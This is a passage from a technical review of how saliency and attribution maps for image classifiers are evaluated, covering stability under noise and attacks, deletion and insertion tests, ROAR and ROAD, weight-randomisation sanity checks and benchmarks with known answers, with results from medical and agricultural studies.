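|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.2% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Supervised contrastive | 85.9% | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Triplet | 82.6% | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The network with the most stable maps also had the least class-specific ones, possibly because supervised contrastive training produced the most compact highlights. Two compact maps share a large empty background, which could raise the SSIM in both comparisons. The gain in stability (0.23) was larger than the loss of class specificity (0.14), so a combined score such as COSE would favour this network without showing the loss. On CIFAR-10, the maps for different classes were almost completely dissimilar with all three losses, so there was no clear trade-off.

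Arrighi and colleagues also tested Eigen-CAM, which highlights the main pattern in a network's last feature maps without using a target class. With cross-entropy training on the ImageNet subset, its SSIM after noise was 0.61, compared with 0.38 for Grad-CAM. On stability alone, Eigen-CAM would therefore rank above Grad-CAM, even though it can't explain one class rather than another.

Grad-CAM's SSIM of 0.38 is surprisingly low compared with the 0.885 that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found, especially as the noise behind the 0.38 was much fainter, at about one grey level out of 255. The two studies used different networks, training and SSIM software, so SSIMs from different studies shouldn't be compared directly.

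*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) proposes checking whether the features and network parameters that strongly affect the prediction also strongly affect the map. In a linear classifier, gradient times input passes the feature part of this test, because changing a pixel changes the logit and that pixel's score by the same amount. The plain gradient gives the correct local effect of each pixel but fails, because changing a pixel doesn't change the gradient. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) applies an idea similar to the PSC to models that control robots. It correlates changes in the robot's actions with changes in the maps, but under geometric, patch and texture changes.

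### Why do natural and worst-case tests rank methods differently?

Grad-CAM was the most stable method under natural changes in the COSE study and in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's study. In the radiograph study, however, its maps were the least similar to their originals, with an SSIM of 0.32 on both networks.

Averaging can explain this. Suppose Grad-CAM averages the gradient over a 7 by 7 grid, and a change to the image raises or lowers the gradient by 1 in each of the 49 cells. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the average typically moves by about 1/7, but if an optimiser makes all the signs the same, the average moves by 1. Averaging protects a map from noise much better than from a deliberate attack. An attacker can also adjust about 150,000 pixel values in a 224 by 224 colour image to control a map with only 49 independent scores.

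In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, guided backpropagation and LRP were noticeably more resilient to random noise than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Yet Dombrowski and colleagues could make both methods reproduce a map of their choice. Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which may be why faint noise has little effect on its maps.

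The worst-case ranking also depends on how similarity is measured. Grad-CAM's maps moved furthest from the originals, but they also resembled the target square least. On the DenseNet, their SSIM with the target was 0.65, compared with 0.83 or more for the other methods. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to reproduce a sharp square, so an attacker can easily displace its highlights but has less control over their shape. Grad-CAM is therefore the least robust method against attacks that remove the original highlights, but the most robust against attacks that create a precise false pattern.

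Random tests require much less computation than targeted ones, and *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) uses one for its stability scores while describing it as the weaker test. Ghorbani and colleagues found that optimised changes can alter the maps far more than random noise of the same size, so good results on random noise are little evidence that the maps will resist tampering.

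## How is faithfulness tested by removing pixels?

To test faithfulness, researchers have to compare a map with the model. They usually use a removal test, which deletes or restores pixels in order of their scores and tracks the model's output. Tests of stability and responsiveness compare maps with one another, so a map can pass them even if it has little to do with the model's decision.

### Deletion and insertion

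The oldest version, pixel flipping, replaces pixels or small regions with a fill such as black, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the class score after each step. In 2018, Petsiuk and colleagues turned this into two measures, deletion and insertion, which are now the most popular. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, describe the procedure for an image with $N$ pixels:

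1. Sort the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. For deletion, replace the top $k$ pixels of the image with the fill. For insertion, start from an image that contains only fill and restore the top $k$ pixels.
3. Run the model on the result and record the probability $P_t$ of the target class.
4. Repeat for every $k$ from 1 to $N$ and average the probabilities.

The average is the area under the curve:

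$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} P_t\big(x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} P_t\big(x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

A faithful map should have a low deletion area, because the probability collapses early, and a high insertion area, because it recovers early. For example, an image of only four patches might give these probabilities:

| Patches deleted or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
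|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Insertion | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Averaging the four values gives a deletion area of (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.20, and the insertion area is 0.76. Some studies report the difference, which is 0.56 here. The trapezoid rule also uses the starting value and gives 0.30 for the same deletion curve. For a curve that falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in 20 steps instead of four, the two rules would still differ by 0.02, which is as large as the gap between some attribution methods.

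Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score does not change either result. If both use the same fill, restoring the top $k$ pixels produces the same image as deleting the $N-k$ lowest-scoring ones. Insertion therefore produces the same images as deleting pixels from lowest score to highest.

### Order, fill, patch size and score

The order of removal can change which methods look best. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 by deleting the most important pixels first, then by deleting the least important first. When deleted pixels were replaced with a constant value, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01. Some disagreement between the rankings is legitimate. If either of a cat's eyes is enough for the network to recognise it, a map that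 highlights only the left eye does badly when the most important pixels are deleted first, because the right eye remains, but does well when the least important are deleted first.

The value that replaces a removed pixel can change which map scores best, even for a linear model. Suppose the logit is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the image is (1, 4). Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the logit by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 4. The best map under this test ranks the second pixel first, as gradient times input does. If the test instead darkens each pixel by 0.5, the logit falls by 1.5 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the best map ranks the first pixel first, as the plain gradient does.

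*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients get the best possible deletion score for a linear model if the fill is zero. It gives a similar proof for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1, because the effect of the noise depends on a pixel's weight, not its value. This noise lowers the logit only where the weight is negative, so the sorting must account for sign. In tests of more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 with 11 fills, the deletion ranking varied greatly with the fill.

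Grabska-Barwińska (2020) notes in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* that removing single pixels leaves a speckled pattern, which tends to ruin a network's performance wherever the pixels are. Removing larger patches causes less of this damage, but the 256 pixels in a 16 by 16 patch are removed together, so the test can't measure whether the method ranked them correctly relative to each other.

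Finally, the curve can plot the logit or the probability. If the logits of three classes are 15, 5 and 0, and deleting a patch lowers the first to 10, that logit falls by a third but its probability only falls from 0.99995 to 0.993. The target can also be the predicted class or the true one. On misclassified images, the true class starts with a lower probability, which tends to reduce both areas regardless of the map's quality.

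### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that a photograph with blacked-out patches is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything the network saw in training. If the network's output changes sharply, the cause may be the unfamiliar image rather than the loss of important pixels.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found that a ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of normal ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

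This problem affects insertion more than deletion because insertion starts from an image with no original content. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out-of-distribution for the network, while most of the deletion score came from more normal ones. Insertion rankings changed less with the fill, but this isn't necessarily an advantage. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion scores are highest for whichever method brings the image in-distribution soonest.

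### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). In every training and test image, they replace the pixels an attribution method ranks highest (the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

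They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones at the top. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

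They then tested attribution methods on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food-101. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did worse than a random choice of pixels at every level of removal. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

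ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in total. Some of these datasets were for a companion test that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) runs ROAR on the small images of CIFAR-10 because retraining on ImageNet would have taken too long.

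A more basic problem is that ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that the maps explain. Suppose a network recognises cats by their fur, and a faithful map highlights the fur. A network retrained on images without fur can learn to use the ears instead, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of a test of which features matter in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that redundant features can hide the effect of removing pixels. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. This seems reasonable, but it means that a bad ROAR score, like the plain gradient's, is less informative than a good one.

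### Filling the holes less visibly

Retraining also creates a problem, because the shape of the holes can reveal the class. Rong and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect map highlights the object, so the test cuts a hole on that side. The retrained network can still classify the image from the position of the hole, so the perfect map gets a very poor score.

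They describe this leak with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the image after filling, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The test should measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask, which the third term can cancel. But when the removed pixels are filled with a constant value, the image shows exactly which pixels are missing, so the third term is close to zero and cancels almost none of the mask's information.

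The leak is large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, and it classified CIFAR-10 images with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. The most revealing masks came from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients. The leak may therefore explain part of SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR, although Hooker and colleagues used larger images.

Rong and colleagues' solution, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the removed pixels hard to see. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the average is 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

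With this fill, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders rose from 0.01 to 0.58. Retraining also made much less difference. The rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

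However, a fill that hides the hole well may remove little information. ROAD fills a missing pixel in an even patch of sky with almost its original colour, so it would find little effect even if the network relied on that pixel. Picard and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test deletes the snow, a generative model fills the gap with new snow. The researchers found that standard fills either leave information in the image or push the image out of distribution. Their own fill, an image optimised to produce zero activation in the network's penultimate layer, gives a better compromise but has to be made separately for each network.

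*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAD on three ImageNet classifiers because of the leak in standard deletion and insertion. Other work avoids holes altogether. For example, *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input.

### Do these tests favour blurry maps?

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that smoothing a map usually improves its score. They tested two kinds of smoothing on nine types of map, three datasets and three levels of removal, which gave 81 comparisons for each kind. The two kinds improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 comparisons, and the score in a version of ROAD in 76 and 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported one such improvement, which brought a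 method level with Grad-CAM.

Blurring a map uses neither the image nor the network, so it can't add information about how the network works. Song and colleagues conclude that a better score doesn't show that a map contains more of this information. However, no method of removing noise adds information, and removing noise can still make an estimate more accurate. If the map's specks are errors, blurring should improve its score even on a good test.

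Their comparison of two random controls is harder to dismiss. On photographs of 200 bird species, they removed either randomly scattered pixels or one random rectangle, then retrained the network. The table gives the retrained network's accuracy.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

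When the network is retrained, removing a rectangle looks like a far better attribution method than removing scattered pixels, even though neither choice depends on the network. A network can reconstruct an image with scattered pixels missing, but not one in which a rectangle covers the bird. Without retraining, removing scattered pixels can be more destructive because the resulting pattern is so unusual. Doing better than random is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the random control has the same shape as the map.

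### Stopping when the predicted class changes

Some tests record how much of the image has to change before the network predicts a different class. This measure can give different results from the area under a probability curve. A fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 affects the area a lot but leaves the prediction the same, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes the same distinction for text models.

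Grabska-Barwińska's version removes pixels until the class flips and records the share of the signal that has gone:

$$e = 1 - \frac{\|x_s\|_2}{\|x\|_2}$$

Here $x_s$ is the image when the network's decision flips. If the length of the image vector has fallen from 100 to 70, $e$ is 0.3. When the least important pixels are removed first, a higher value is better because the decision has lasted longer. As a control, she repeats the test with maps that the same method produced for other images. These maps have the same smoothness and typical shapes as the real one, which avoids most of the problem with random pixels. In VGG-16, the plain gradient did better on this test than gradient times input.

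Valle, Pimentel and Veloso (2020), in *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations*, don't delete anything. They add a faint change to the whole image:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, R \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

The test changes each pixel value in the direction that makes the current prediction less likely, which is given by the sign of the loss gradient $\nabla_x J$. The size of each change is $\epsilon$ times the pixel's weight in $R$, the attribution map rescaled to a standard size. The test finds the smallest $\epsilon$ that changes the predicted class, then repeats the search with an inverted map that gives the least relevant pixels the most weight. The score is the second $\epsilon$ minus the first, so higher is better. For a VGG-16, the median score was 81 for the plain gradient, 43 for guided backpropagation, 41 for LRP, 20 for Grad-CAM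 and 16 for SmoothGrad.

The plain gradient came last or nearly last in many other tests, but its success here is expected because this test moves every pixel in the direction given by the gradient. The test therefore measures local effects, not which object the decision depends on.

A more recent option is the Minimal Deletion Set, which *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes as the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

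### A breast MRI classifier

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much these choices still matter. They tested a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as healthy, benign or malignant. They deleted patches with three fills and with attention masking, which needs no fill because it makes the transformer ignore the patch. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

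| Method | Black | Minimum of the image | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, no method was clearly better than a random order. The fill was far darker than anything in the test scans, so it probably disrupted the network so badly that the order of removal hardly mattered. The methods differed from a random order much more clearly with attention masking. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights from all layers with the gradient of the target class, were always the best two, but their ranking depended on the fill and on how much of the curve was counted. With attention masking, Gradient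 Attention Rollout did better than Grad-CAM over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117).

Poolpol and colleagues also warn against comparing maps for a particular class with maps that have no target class, such as plain attention maps. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of the last layer's attention weights. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from targeting a specific class. But the averaged version also used absolute gradients, so removing the target class was not the only change.

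The classifier was right in only 57% of the 116 test cases. A map can be faithful to a bad model, so the comparison is still valid, but the ranking may not hold for a more accurate classifier.

### Diseased leaves

A map can do worse than random on deletion but better than random on insertion. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd with 99.5% accuracy, and tested its attribution maps on 200 images.

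| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

Their explanation is that the leaf fills most of the picture and signs of disease are spread across it, so deleting one compact region leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere, while random deletion damages the whole leaf. They conclude that insertion is the more informative test for such images.

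This is plausible, but the random scores point to another possible cause. With the same fill, random deletion and random insertion produce the same kinds of image, so their areas should be about equal. They were 0.512 and 0.505 in the MRI study, but 0.225 and 0.902 here, so the two tests probably used different fills, although Mandal and colleagues mention only a blurred one. If deletion used black, random deletion would have covered the leaf with black specks, which resemble noise. Strong noise cut the network's accuracy to 20%, while all but the strongest blur left it above 90%, so random deletion may have scored best because of this resemblance. Deleting random regions as compact as Grad-CAM's would help distinguish the two explanations.

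### Current scores for vision transformers

Schinagl and colleagues compared attribution methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using two vision transformers that differ in patch size. The scores are for the predicted class and are averaged over black, grey and blurred fills.

| Method | ViT-B/16 deletion | ViT-B/16 insertion | ViT-B/32 deletion | ViT-B/32 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
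| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.234 | 0.529 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.190 | 0.554 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.192 | 0.550 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.197 | 0.594 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.170 | 0.609 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.147 | 0.565 |
| AHA, refined | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.126 | 0.608 |

LeGrad uses gradients with respect to the attention weights, and TIS removes sets of patches from the transformer's input and measures the effect. Grad-CAM came last on both networks, although it was among the best on the MRI scans.

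Schinagl and colleagues also deleted the highest-scoring regions and tracked the network's accuracy instead of the probability. For the ViT-B/16, this ranked all ten settings they tested in the same order as the deletion score did. Counting class changes and measuring probabilities can therefore agree closely when the removal order and the fills are the same.

MDA and AHA are special cases because they optimise the test scores directly. MDA searches for the best order of patches for each image. AHA, introduced by Schinagl and colleagues, is a separate network trained to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion areas, and its refined version takes three more optimisation steps for each image. They trained it on regions rather than single pixels because it might otherwise have learned fine patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which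 also optimises insertion directly, points out that a high insertion area shows only that the retained pixels are enough to make the model confident along that particular sequence of images. AHA's lead therefore comes partly from training on the test scores, though Schinagl and colleagues report that it also does well on ROAD, which it was not trained on.

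## What do tests with a known answer show, and do the tests agree?

Removal tests depend on choices such as the fill and the patch size, and nobody knows the correct map for a real network. Some researchers therefore construct cases where they know at least part of the answer. If they replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, a faithful map should change. If they design the training images so that only one object reveals the label, a faithful map should highlight that object.

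### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some attribution maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network at all. Their randomisation test can expose such maps:

1. Compute the map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
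3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

This is the cascading version. The layer-by-layer version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others, which helps show which layers a map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues tested several small networks and an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 steps.

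The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed both versions of the test because their maps stayed almost the same whichever layers were randomized. This fits the theory of Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image even when the filters are random.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM produced substantially different maps for this network than for one trained on the correct labels. The guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still assigned positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, so a person could easily have mistaken them for a sensible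 explanation.

### Keeping or dropping the signs

Whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input pass depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the map values or takes their absolute values. With absolute values, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the Inception network were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high. With signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop for Integrated Gradients.

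The image alone can produce such a high correlation. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are 0 and the rest are 1, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients. Both products are zero at every black pixel. The two maps have a rank correlation of 0.98 if we take absolute values, but 0 if we keep the signs.

The zeros aren't mistakes, because if a pixel is already zero, setting it to zero has no effect in any network. So a high correlation between the absolute maps is weak evidence against the method.

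### Trained features below random layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the top layers are randomised. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the lake should get a low score before and after randomisation.

Skip connections preserve even more, because part of the signal bypasses the random layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. The LRP maps also hardly changed, which was appropriate because the network's output had changed so little.

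Strong activations also tend to remain influential in networks without skip connections. Suppose a unit with random weights receives $n_L$ strong activations and $n_S$ weak ones, and each strong activation is $K$ times as large as each weak one. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is

$$\frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left( \frac{1}{K} \sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}} \right)$$

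With equal numbers of strong and weak activations and $K = 5$, the probability is about 6%, so the image regions with strong activations usually dominate whatever the random weights are. But with 25 weak activations for each strong one, the probability rises to 25%, the same as for two groups of equal size and equal activations. The result also covers only one unit, not a whole network.

Binder and colleagues found that the randomisation test and a removal test gave conflicting results. In the removal test, which used three ImageNet classifiers, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but guided backpropagation did worse than these three on the randomisation test. Blurring may have helped guided backpropagation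 in the removal test because it removes edges and texture, which the method tends to highlight.

Noise also lowers the SSIM between two maps, so a noisy method can score well on the randomisation test even if its maps contain little information. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether the weights affect a map, but can't rank the methods that pass.

### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to make the test more reliable in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Their smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so the network loses its trained features at the start.

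Averaging made the gradient methods look worse and barely affected guided backpropagation. But the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell only from 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18. So noise that averaging can remove seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

Their efficient version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into the bins of a histogram and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly across the bins:

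$$\xi = -\sum_{b} p_b \log p_b, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}}{\xi_{\text{trained}}}$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. If the entropy is 2.0 for the trained network and 2.5 for the random one, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more complex when the network is random, so a higher score is better.

This avoids SSIM's bias towards noise, but a histogram doesn't record where the attribution values are in the image. If randomisation moved all the highlights from a dog to the lawn without changing their values, the test score would be 0, the same as for an edge detector whose output never changes.

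The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original result. No method was best on every dataset and network, and in some settings a random map ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. All the attribution methods changed to some extent when the network was random, so Hedström and colleagues consider them all to pass the basic yes/no test.

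### Chest radiographs

A yes/no test needs a threshold for how much the maps must change. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) passed a method if randomising the network changed its maps at least as much as switching to another radiograph would. They trained one Inception v3 to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and another to detect pneumonia. The table gives the SSIM between the maps of the trained and fully randomised networks, with the threshold in brackets.

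| Method | Pneumothorax | Result | Pneumonia | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 (0.239) | Fails | 0.173 (0.200) | Passes |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314) | Fails | 0.253 (0.315) | Passes |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (0.239) | Fails | 0.230 (0.212) | Fails |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 (0.501) | Fails | 0.324 (0.600) | Passes |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631) | Fails | 0.723 (0.646) | Fails |
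| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435) | Passes | 0.369 (0.542) | Passes |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359) | Passes | 0.234 (0.299) | Passes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627) | Passes | 0.494 (0.564) | Passes |

On pneumothorax, the plain gradient failed and guided backpropagation passed, the opposite of what Adebayo and colleagues found. But the margins were only 0.011 and 0.004. Each threshold is an average over 50 random pairs of maps and has a sampling error of about 0.01, so a different 50 pairs could have reversed both results. Guided backpropagation also stayed above the threshold until the very last layer was random.

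Arun and colleagues also checked how well the maps located the disease, using regions marked as abnormal in the two datasets. XRAI did best on both diseases, although it failed both randomisation tests. Its maps located the disease better when they came from trained networks than from random ones, so they must depend on the weights to some extent. XRAI scores whole regions of the image, which may keep the SSIM high even when the scores change. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad passed the randomisation test, but the random network's maps located the disease better than the trained network's.

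### Photographs of sick cattle

In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, Valerio and Ticona (2026) applied the cascading test to six newer pretrained networks, three convolutional networks and three vision transformers. They trained only a final linear layer on each. They used Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks and the product of gradient and activation for the transformers.

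These maps passed the randomisation test. On 12 images, randomising only the last block of the pretrained network reduced the correlation with the original maps to between −0.07 and 0.11. For comparison, maps from separately trained sets of final layers had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98.

LeGrad, which Valerio and Ticona also computed for the three transformers, gave a different result:

| Transformer | Correlation, last block random | Images with a new predicted class | Correlation, all blocks random |
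|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 0.958 | 8 of 12 | 0.003 |
| CLIP | 0.938 | 4 of 12 | −0.060 |
| MAE | 0.957 | 6 of 12 | 0.122 |

The LeGrad maps therefore depend on the network, but they hardly responded to a change that altered many of its predictions. Some of this similarity might be expected under Binder and colleagues' argument, since the earlier blocks kept their trained weights. However, the gradient–activation maps from the same partly random networks changed almost completely. Valerio and Ticona decided not to use LeGrad for their published maps. Twelve images are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.11 is large.

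Passing the test doesn't show that a map highlights the disease, and even a map that does may be unfaithful, because the network may use something else. Valerio and Ticona shrank each photograph to 16 coloured blocks, too coarse to show a blister or a lump. A simple classifier still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.527 on a separate set of photographs, compared with 0.333 for guessing and 0.906 for the best network. Foot-and-mouth disease often appeared in close-ups of open mouths, for example, so the composition of a photograph partly revealed its label.

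### Building the answer into the images

Researchers can design a task so that they know what the network uses. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) did this in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* because they thought the choice of task had distorted the randomisation test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may do so too. Similar maps would then not be evidence against the method.

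In their analysis, the task affects both the trained network and the images, so it can confuse the comparison between trained and random networks. They propose averaging the difference over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( M(x; f_t) - M(x; f_0) \big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

Here $f_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, $f_0$ is a random network, and $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ comes from task $t$. If this effect is clearly different from zero, the method's output depends on the network.

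One experiment used MNIST images with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added to each. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. A second experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs placed next to each other, such as an espresso and a baboon. A ResNet18 learned to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five classes, with about 77% accuracy.

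In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passes the comparison with a random network when the image contains something that the trained network has learned to ignore. This is consistent with the finding that its maps are nearly the same for every target class, because the maps can depend on which features the network has learned to detect without showing which class each feature supports. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and didn't measure how often either method was right.

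BAM, a benchmark that Yang and Kim introduced in 2019, does measure this. As Li and colleagues describe it, the benchmark combines objects from one photo collection with scenes from another. For each correctly classified image, it takes the average attribution inside the object's outline:

$$S(f, x) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, M_i(x; f)}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for pixels on the object and 0 elsewhere. The model contrast score compares this average between two networks. A network that names objects should rely on the pasted dog more than a network that names scenes. If the dog's average attribution is 0.8 for the object network and 0.3 for the scene network, the contrast is 0.5. An edge detector would get 0, because it gives the same map for both.

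Another BAM measure, the input dependence rate, compares the same region with and without the object. Li and colleagues ran a test of this type with pasted objects, and the plain gradient did best.

These benchmarks establish what the network needs to predict the label, but not everything that influences its output. A scene network does not need the pasted dog, but its logits may still react to the dog's outline, and a faithful map would show this. Pasted objects also have unnatural edges and positions and are unrelated to the scene. In ordinary photographs, boats usually appear on water, and a network may use both. A method that separates a pasted boat from a kitchen may not be able to show how much a network relies on the boat and how much on the water.

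Fully artificial images allow more control, but may be even less representative. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tried generating images from simple rules so that they would know the correct map. This worked only with very simple networks, and the results didn't match those for more complex networks and datasets. The synthetic patches of Khakzar and colleagues avoid this problem because they work with an ordinary trained network, but they look nothing like real objects.

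### Do the metrics give consistent rankings?

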